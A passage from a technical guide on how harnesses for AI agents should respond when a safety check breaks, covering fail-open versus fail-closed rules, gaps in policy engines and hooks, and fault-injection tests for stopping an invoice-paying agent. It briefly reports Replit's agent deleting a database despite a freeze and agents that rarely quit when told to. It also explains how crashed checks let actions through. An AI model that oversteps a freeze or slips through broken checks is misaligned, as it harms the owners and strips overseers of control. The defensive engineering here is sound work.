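| Cost of blocking | $5 | $5 |
| Better response | Block | Allow and record |

The recording matters because an unchecked action that nobody knows about is a silent failure.

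The estimates can be rough. In production, blocking is better unless the chance of harm is below 5 / 50,000 = 0.01%, a tenth of the estimate. In the test environment, allowing is better unless the chance exceeds 5 / 100 = 5%, fifty times the estimate. A company can make a first estimate by counting how many of the actions the check rejected in the past were harmful.

### When one breakage affects many actions

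The rule treats each action separately, but a broken check affects every action until somebody repairs it. If 400 payments arrive while the check is down, multiplying the production figures by 400 gives an expected loss of $20,000 for allowing them all and a cost of $2,000 for blocking them.

Neither total is reliable. If the outage lasts past the bank's nightly deadline and each late payment incurs a $100 fee, blocking costs $40,000, and under the rule, sending the payments unchecked is now the better choice. But whatever broke the check may also have affected the agent. If there is a 1% chance that a corrupted supplier file crashed the check and gave the agent 400 wrong account numbers, that adds 1% × 400 × $50,000 = $200,000 to the expected loss from sending the payments.

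The company should therefore apply the rule to a whole outage as well as to a single action. When both totals are large, a reduced mode, such as paying only exact matches to approved orders, may be better than blocking or allowing every payment.

Blocking can also slow the recovery from a larger failure. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives the example of a machine that goes down. Kubernetes marks the programs on it as not ready so that traffic goes elsewhere. If those updates need approval from a check, and there are so many that the check times out, the traffic takes longer to move.

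### When someone breaks the check on purpose

The 0.1% figure comes from ordinary operation. If an attacker can crash the check, for instance by putting strange characters in an invoice, the payment that follows is probably the one the attacker wants. Let *q* be the share of breakages that are deliberate, and assume that the action after a deliberate breakage is always harmful. Then

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.1%

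In the test environment, *p* exceeds the 5% limit once *q* reaches about 4.9%, so the harness should block there too if roughly one breakage in twenty is an attack.

Failing closed also lets an attacker halt the company's payments by breaking the check. That is usually a smaller loss than a theft, but it is a reason to protect the check against overload and to alert staff if it breaks repeatedly.

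### Microsoft's decision to deny

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents. An ADR, or architecture decision record, is a short document recording an engineering design choice and the reasons for it. This one, accepted on 10 April 2026, concerns the policy engine in an open-source toolkit. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes the engine as code that intercepts every agent action before it runs.

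If the engine hits an unexpected error while evaluating a rule, such as a timeout or malformed data, it denies the action and logs the error with a copy of the data it was evaluating. The engineers considered allowing the action instead, which would be simpler and avoid refusing legitimate work. They rejected this because an attacker could trigger errors to bypass every rule, and one such gap could undermine a system that many customers share. They also ruled out a setting that would let operators choose to allow actions when errors occur (fail-open).

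They accept that a mistake in the rules, such as an invalid search pattern, will block legitimate actions until somebody corrects it. They argue that people notice and fix a blocked action quickly, while an unchecked one may go undetected. This is persuasive for a tool that people use during the day, but at 2 am nobody will notice a blocked invoice run unless the harness alerts them. The record contains no estimate of how often errors occur or what a long outage would cost.

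### What the engine doesn't count as an error

A rule about errors doesn't help if the engine fails to recognise one. A draft specification for the same engine, Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), repeats the duty to deny after an error but allows actions in several situations that look much like errors:

- **No rule matches.** The default is to allow the action.
- **No policy file has loaded.** The default is again to allow.
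- **A field is missing.** The engine treats the condition as false. A rule that denies payments above £5,000 therefore doesn't apply to an order with no amount field.
- **Every outside rule service returns an error.** The engine skips them all and uses the default.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, which requires denial after errors in communicating with such a service, so two programmers could both follow the specification and build engines that behave differently in the same outage.

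A company can close most of these gaps by changing the default to "deny" and listing the actions it permits. It also has to make sure at least one policy file has loaded, because the changed default doesn't exist without one.

### Kubernetes leaves the choice to the operator

Kubernetes lets the operator decide for each check. Before it creates, changes or deletes something, it can send the request to an outside program, called an admission webhook, for approval. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two settings for when the webhook returns an unrecognised error or doesn't respond in time. "Fail" rejects the request and "Ignore" lets it continue. The time limit is ten seconds by default, and operators can set it from one to 30 seconds.

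The setting can differ by type of request. In one example from the documentation, a webhook set to Ignore handles most requests, and a second one set to Fail handles changes to users' permissions. This resembles grading actions by risk class. Operators can also restrict a webhook to environments with particular labels, such as "prod" and "staging".

Kubernetes also distinguishes webhooks that modify a request from those that only accept or reject it. Suppose one webhook adds a security setting to new programs that lack it, and another rejects any program without it. Kubernetes recommends letting the first fail open and checking the final result. If the first webhook is down, programs that already have the setting can still start, and the second rejects the rest.

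Failing closed, or blocking when a safeguard breaks, can leave a system unable to repair itself. If a webhook has to approve every new program and its own machine fails, Kubernetes can't start a replacement because no webhook is running to approve it. Two webhooks that check each other can block each other in the same way. Kubernetes advises operators to exempt the area where the webhook runs from its checks. Its documentation also shows a "breakglass" rule that lets specially authorised users bypass the check.

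When Kubernetes counts rejected requests, it separates those that a webhook refused from those that failed because the webhook broke. A harness for an invoice-processing agent should do the same, because a sudden rise in refusals may mean that the agent is misbehaving, while a rise in errors means that somebody has to repair the check.

### Why Google and Cloudflare chose to fail open

On 12 June 2025, a broken check disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, a system called Service Control checks requests against policies and quotas. Someone added a policy with blank fields, which spread to every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted in every region. According to a copy of the report that Ventrata, a customer, posted, Google then promised to isolate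 these checks and make them fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other people's websites, reached a similar conclusion after two global outages in late 2025. One began when its software received data for its bot-detection model that it couldn't read. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a new approach in which the software first keeps using the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no such configuration is available, the software fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and bot detection fails open. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes an earlier plan under which some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

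These choices are consistent with Microsoft's. If Cloudflare's bot check fails open, some unwanted traffic gets through, whereas failing closed makes customers' websites unreachable, so *L* is small and *C* is very large. For an agent that can delete a database or send money, *L* is usually very large and *C* is small. Microsoft's refusal to offer a switch seems reasonable for such actions, but too strict for an agent that only reads public web pages.

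### A configuration for three environments

Because the losses differ so much, the company should write down a failure mode for each environment. For the invoice agent, the configuration might look like this:

| | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Simulated | The bank's test service | Real |
| Trigger | The check returns an error or takes over 10 seconds | The check returns an error, takes over 2 seconds or can't read its rules | Same as staging |
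| Response | Send the payment and mark it as unchecked | Hold payments and retry the check; reading may continue | Same as staging |
| Time limit | Stop after 100 unchecked payments | Stop the job after five minutes | Same as staging |
| State saved | The last routine checkpoint | The ledger, the held payments and a new checkpoint | Same as staging |
| Evidence kept | The error and a list of unchecked payments, for a week | The orders, the error and the version of the rules, for a month | The same records, for as long as each payment's risk class requires |
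| Who may restart | Any developer | The engineer running the test | An engineer and the finance manager together |

In development, a wrong payment moves no money, but a blocked one interrupts a programmer. The limit of 100 keeps the team from working for weeks without the check.

In production, the harness holds payments for up to five minutes when the check fails, which is long enough for a brief network fault to pass. If the check recovers in that time, the harness submits the held payments to it and continues without alerting staff. An attacker who breaks the check for a minute can only delay payments, because each one must still pass the check. If the check is still down after five minutes, the harness stops the job and alerts the staff on duty.

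Staging is used to rehearse releases, so it copies production except where a difference is unavoidable. It has no real money to protect, so the decision rule alone would allow its payments when the safeguard breaks. Blocking them is still worth the delay because it tests whether the blocking works.

### How the wrong setting takes effect

If nobody declares a failure mode, the software's default applies, and defaults vary. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the default for webhooks changed from Ignore to Fail between two versions of the interface. After the upgrade, a configuration that omitted the setting would block requests when a webhook failed, instead of allowing them as before. Add-ons can also set their own value. For example, KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* documentation for version 2.14 shows that the add-on installs its checks with Ignore.

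Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can attach scripts called hooks that run before a tool call and can block it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the simpler of two ways for a hook to report its decision is an exit code, a number the script returns when it finishes. Code 2 blocks the call, but after any other error code the call normally goes ahead. A script that crashes typically returns 1, so a broken check lets the action through.

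Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127*, a vendor's blog post, relays a user's report that a space in a folder name kept eleven hooks from starting, so they missed 6,865 invocations in one session. According to claude.nagdy.me, an unofficial guide, newer versions of Claude Code have a setting that makes a failed hook block the action, but developers have to turn it on. It is safer if the harness cannot start until someone has chosen whether a failed hook blocks or allows the action.

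A test setting can also reach production. Kubernetes recommends installing a new modifying webhook with Ignore in a test area before using it more widely. If a team does the same with a webhook that is supposed to reject requests, someone must remember to switch it to Fail. Microsoft's draft offers some protection, because a rule file in a development folder can't override a denial from the folder above. But it also lets a file declare that it inherits nothing, so anyone who can edit that file can remove all the parent folder's rules, including its denials.

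For the invoice agent, the payment gateway is a better safeguard. It holds the only credential for the real bank, and it can require a new approval from the check for every order. If someone copies the development settings into production, the harness will try to send unchecked payments, but the gateway will reject them.

If the harness can't read its configuration file, it may also be unable to read the instruction to block or allow, so its own code has to contain a default. For payments, that default should be to block. Cloudflare keeps using the last readable version, which avoids many unnecessary stops, but the old rules may not include a block that staff placed on a supplier this afternoon. The harness could use them for an hour, say, and then stop. It should also reject settings it doesn't recognise. Microsoft's draft requires the engine to ignore them so that old software can read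 newer files, but a misspelled "deny" setting could then be dropped without warning.

Finally, production may depend on code that has never run anywhere else. Google released the faulty Service Control code region by region, but the rollout didn't reveal the fault because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's conclusion that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code in stages, would have exposed the fault in staging. If the invoice agent fails open in development and staging, its blocking code will first run during a real outage.

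The same is true of the emergency bypass. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so an outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. It has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

### FAILSAFE.md

Some developers write such rules in a text file for the agent to read. FAILSAFE.md (2026) is a template for such a file, meant for the project's main folder. By default, after three unexpected errors or when costs reach three times their usual level, the agent returns to the last clean version of the code and a data snapshot no more than 24 hours old. It notifies a person and waits for approval to restart.

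This is an informal format, although its website calls it an open standard. The site also offers its own domain name for sale and cites no test showing that agents obey the file. Evidence on whether agents follow similar instructions is mixed. When Bonagiri and colleagues told agents to quit in risky situations, some models often quit and others rarely did. Replit's agent deleted a database despite an explicit freeze.

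The default snapshot settings also need checking. The agent takes a snapshot every 30 minutes and keeps the latest ten, so during continuous work the oldest is about five hours old. The silent failures in Wu's assistant all lasted longer than that.

A file like this can still help staff agree on what the safe state is and who may approve a restart. For the invoice agent, the harness and the gateway would have to enforce those decisions, because the model might misread the file or never open it.

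## How can anyone know that the stop will work?

Staff have to test the stop before they need it, because a fault in it can otherwise go unnoticed until then. For example, the payment gateway may go a year without having to cut the invoice agent off from the bank. If somebody breaks that function in March, perhaps by renaming a setting, payments continue as usual. Nobody notices until November, when the agent starts paying the wrong suppliers and the stop command does nothing.

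### How often to test

Engineers who design safety equipment for industrial plants have a simple formula for this. Suppose a shut-off valve develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of τ. Just after a test, the valve almost certainly works. The chance that it has failed since then grows to about λτ just before the next test, so the average probability of failure on demand is half of that:

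PFD ≈ λτ / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a component that develops two such faults per million hours. With yearly tests (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088, or about one failure in 114 demands, which is in the range for SIL 2. Monthly tests (every 730 hours) reduce this to 0.00073, or about one in 1,370, which is in the range for SIL 3. Skipping tests is tempting because nearly all of them will find nothing. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that the component would be found working in about 56 yearly tests before one found it broken.

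The formula holds only for random hardware faults that occur at a constant rate. It also requires that each test reveals every hidden fault and that repairs take almost no time. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption about tests "overly optimistic for many applications", because creating a real emergency to test the equipment is often impractical or dangerous.

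HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calculates the effect of an incomplete test. The valve in this example has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and staff can test it fully only when the plant shuts down every four years. The average is then 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. If staff also move the valve partway every three months, they find the faults that account for 0.009 of those 0.016 failures, while the other 0.007 can stay hidden for up to four years:

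0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.015

Even hourly partial tests couldn't bring the average below 0.014. For the invoice agent, checking only that the stop command reaches the gateway would be a partial test, because the gateway might receive the command and keep accepting orders.

A second stop device helps less when a single fault can disable both devices. If either of two identical devices can stop the machine and they fail independently, the average probability that the stop fails falls to (λτ)² / 3, which is about 0.0001 with yearly tests. If one fault in ten disables both devices, those shared faults alone contribute 0.1 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.0009.

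### Why the formula doesn't fit software

Software fails when an input triggers a design mistake, not because a part has worn out. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* therefore models each demand on a program as an independent trial with a constant probability of failure, *p*. Testing more often helps to estimate *p* but doesn't lower it. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing with this confidence that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 stops without a failure, under conditions that resemble real ones.

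Regular tests are still useful for finding software that has hung or lost its settings, because a missing rule file, like a stuck valve, goes unfixed until someone notices it.

With a language model, *p* isn't constant. Pan and colleagues point out that test evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. If an agent has stopped itself correctly 3,000 times, those tests may be a poor guide to how it will behave after the provider updates the model. This is another reason to put the stop in ordinary code, and to test it after every change as well as every month.

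### Errors that the software had already reported

A stop is a kind of error handling, which relies on rarely run code to respond when something goes wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied how such code fails in practice, using a random sample of 198 serious failures from the bug reports of five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access or their data.

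In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected and signalled an error that need not have been serious, but then handled it wrongly. Among the other failures, the figure was only 25%. The mistakes behind the 92% were often basic:

| What the error-handling code did | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| Shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
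| Contained a note such as "TODO" in place of a finished response | 2% |
| Responded wrongly in a way that any test of that code would have exposed | 23% |
| Made a more complex mistake | 34% |

All but the complex mistakes could have been exposed by simple tests or code reviews, and these simpler mistakes caused 58% of the catastrophic failures. One of the unfinished responses brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

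Errors that software handles correctly rarely lead to bug reports, so the 92% doesn't mean that most error-handling code is wrong. The sample is also more than ten years old and covers only one kind of system, but the recommendation Yuan and colleagues draw from it applies to any stop. They suggest starting from the error-handling code and working backwards to a test that triggers it, since random faults may never reach that code. For the invoice harness, a programmer would list every place where the code catches an error, such as a bank timeout or an unreadable rule file, and write a test for each.

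### Breaking the invoice agent on purpose

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. For the invoice agent, staff could use a copy of the production system, the bank's test service and 20 invoices. Each test would have five steps:

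1. Write down what should happen.
2. Run the job without a fault, to check that the test environment works.
3. Run it again and cause the fault at a chosen moment. To kill the harness between two particular steps, a programmer can add a line of code that ends the process there when a test setting is on.
4. Compare the bank's list of payments with the ledger and the log before restarting anything.
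5. Restart the job, let it finish and compare them again.

The checks depend on the fault:

| Fault | What to check at the bank | What to check in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the harness after it records the intention to pay but before it sends the order | No payment before the restart, and exactly one after it | The intention has no result, and the restarted harness searched the bank's records before sending the order |
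| Kill it after it sends the order but before the bank replies | Exactly one payment after the restart | The restarted harness marked the outcome as unknown until the bank confirmed it |
| Kill it after the reply arrives but before it records the result | Still only one payment after the restart | The harness added the result as a new entry and left the old ones unchanged |
| Fill the disk | No order without a recorded intention | The ledger and the last checkpoint are still readable, and the alert reached a person |
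| Disconnect the log | No new payments while the log is unreachable | The gap is visible, with the times at which it began and ended |
| Disable the policy service | No new payments, although staff can still cancel old ones | The log shows a broken check, not a refusal, and lists the payments on hold |

Staff should run the second test twice, once with the order lost on its way to the bank and once with only the reply lost. Both runs must end with exactly one payment. After each crash, staff should check that someone received an alert and that nothing restarted without permission.

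### What researchers found when they injected faults

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) is the published study closest to these tests. Xu built software that carries out an agent's actions, such as updating a support ticket, and injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action, lost replies and failures to save evidence. A separate database recorded what actually happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, reusing 96 saved model responses from 24 cases.

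The full version combined idempotency keys, a ledger and reconciliation, which means asking the outside system after a crash whether the action took place. Xu compared it with simpler versions and with versions that lacked one part. The counts were the same on both platforms:

| Version | Trials with repeated actions | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions | 117 of 200 each | No way to recover after a crash |
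| Full version | 0 of 200 | Recovered in 300 of 300 trials |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | Outcome unknown in all 100 crashes after an action |
| Without the ledger functions | 0 of 300 | Recovered in 200 of 300 trials |

A company that relied only on idempotency keys would avoid paying a supplier twice, but after a crash it might not know whether it had paid.

In 100 trials where the full version couldn't save its evidence, 75 actions stayed unresolved, because it saved evidence after acting and didn't mark an action as complete without it. The invoice agent may also leave the payment in progress unresolved when staff disconnect its log, and they should include this in the expected result. The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. On Linux that was still 42 actions a second, far more than an agent that makes one payment every 20 seconds needs.

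Xu wrote the software, the faults and the outside system, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The 7,513 trials reuse a few cases, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate situations would be.

In the study's first round, 500 trials per platform were meant to involve lost or delayed replies, but nothing recorded whether the planned fault had occurred. Xu had to count these trials as unknown and run new ones with that record added. Without such a record, a test may "pass" because the fault never happened. *SSCBench* (2026) is a benchmark for assessing whether fault-injection tests of agents give valid evidence.

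Xu's results don't show how an agent reacts to a fault, because the model's responses were fixed in advance. Other projects test this directly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) runs tool-using agents under adjustable sets of faults that imitate failures in live services, and also measures the agents' consistency and robustness. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* inserts wrong content, delays and malformed replies between agents and their tools, and labels each inserted reply. According to its subtitle, "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", which agrees with the earlier finding that the type of fault matters more than the model.

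The harness can also mishandle a model failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had cut off the coordinating agent, and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written. The invoice agent's tests should therefore cut off the model mid-job and check that the harness reports a failure.

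### Breaking each guard

A guard that never raises an alarm may be working or broken. Wu therefore tests each new guard by deliberately causing the problem it is meant to catch, checking that it responds, and then undoing the damage. These tests exposed the 67 checks that had run empty commands for months because their code was in a field with a different name from the one the program running them read. They also exposed guards that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

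Each guard on the invoice agent needs at least two tests. If the limit is £5,000, an order for £5,001 must be held and one for £4,999 must go through. Without the second test, a guard that blocked every order would pass.

These tests also have to cover production, where the settings may differ from those in staging. One way is to send the production gateway an order for £5,001 each morning, payable to another of the company's accounts. If the guard works, the gateway holds the order. If it doesn't, the money only moves between the company's own accounts, and the test program alerts staff. The program shouldn't try to repair the guard. One of Wu's audits corrected the differences it found, and a bug in that audit created duplicate scheduled jobs three times before Wu restricted audits to observing.

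Wu also tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The first attempts revealed gaps, and the guards caught all 16 only after Wu had added more guards.

### Measuring a stop

"It stopped" is too crude a result for comparing one test with the next. Suppose that in a drill the agent starts using wrong account numbers at 2:00 am, and staff record the following:

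| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault to the alarm | 3 minutes |
| Time to stop | From the alarm to the last payment | 40 seconds |
| Work lost | Finished work that the agent has to repeat | 12 invoices read again |
| Duplicate effects | Payments made more than once | 0 |
| Complete records | Payments at the bank with a full set of log entries | 209 of 211 |

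At one payment every 20 seconds, 11 wrong payments go out in those 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Halving the time to stop would prevent only one of them, while halving the time to detect would prevent four or five. Detection often takes most of the time. Wu found that silent failures took ten to a hundred times longer to detect than to repair, and suggests reporting how long they go undetected as a standard measure of reliability.

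Stopping time should be measured up to the last effect outside the system, because a harness may report that it has stopped while a command is still running. To judge the records, staff need to compare the ledger with the bank's list of payments in both directions. Xu calls a payment at the bank with no final ledger entry an orphaned effect. A payment that the ledger shows as complete but the bank never made is a lost effect, and staff won't find it if they only check the bank's list against the ledger.

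False alarms should be measured too. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is wrong, and a check mistakenly flags 1% of the good ones. Over 20 nights of 500 payments, staff will see about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. They will probably start releasing payments without looking. A check that flagged only 0.1% of good payments would cut the false alarms to about ten. Holding only the flagged payment instead of stopping the whole job also helps. Xu's full version blocked none of 1,000 valid actions, but these came from only eight distinct model proposals, and real invoices vary far more.

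### What a passed test can't rule out

Testing one fault at a time misses many real failures. Of the failures that Yuan and colleagues sampled, 77% needed more than one event to trigger them, and in 88% of those the order of the events mattered. But 90% of all the sampled failures needed no more than three events, and almost all could occur on three machines or fewer, so a small test system can reproduce most of them.

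The number of combinations still grows quickly. If each of the six faults in the earlier table can occur at ten different moments, there are 60 single faults to test, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three. At ten minutes per test, the single faults take ten hours, the pairs 12 days and the sets of three about eight months. A company could test the single faults after every change and, every month, the most plausible pairs, such as a full disk followed by a crash. It could cover more by running several copies of the test system at once.

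Testing more combinations doesn't cover a fault that nobody has listed, and most of the incidents in Wu's system were of a kind that nobody had thought of. A stop is easier to test thoroughly if it doesn't depend on what went wrong. The gateway has to reject new orders whatever the harness is doing, so staff can test it while the harness is hung, stuck in a loop or programmed to ignore every stop command. They only need to check whether another order reaches the bank.
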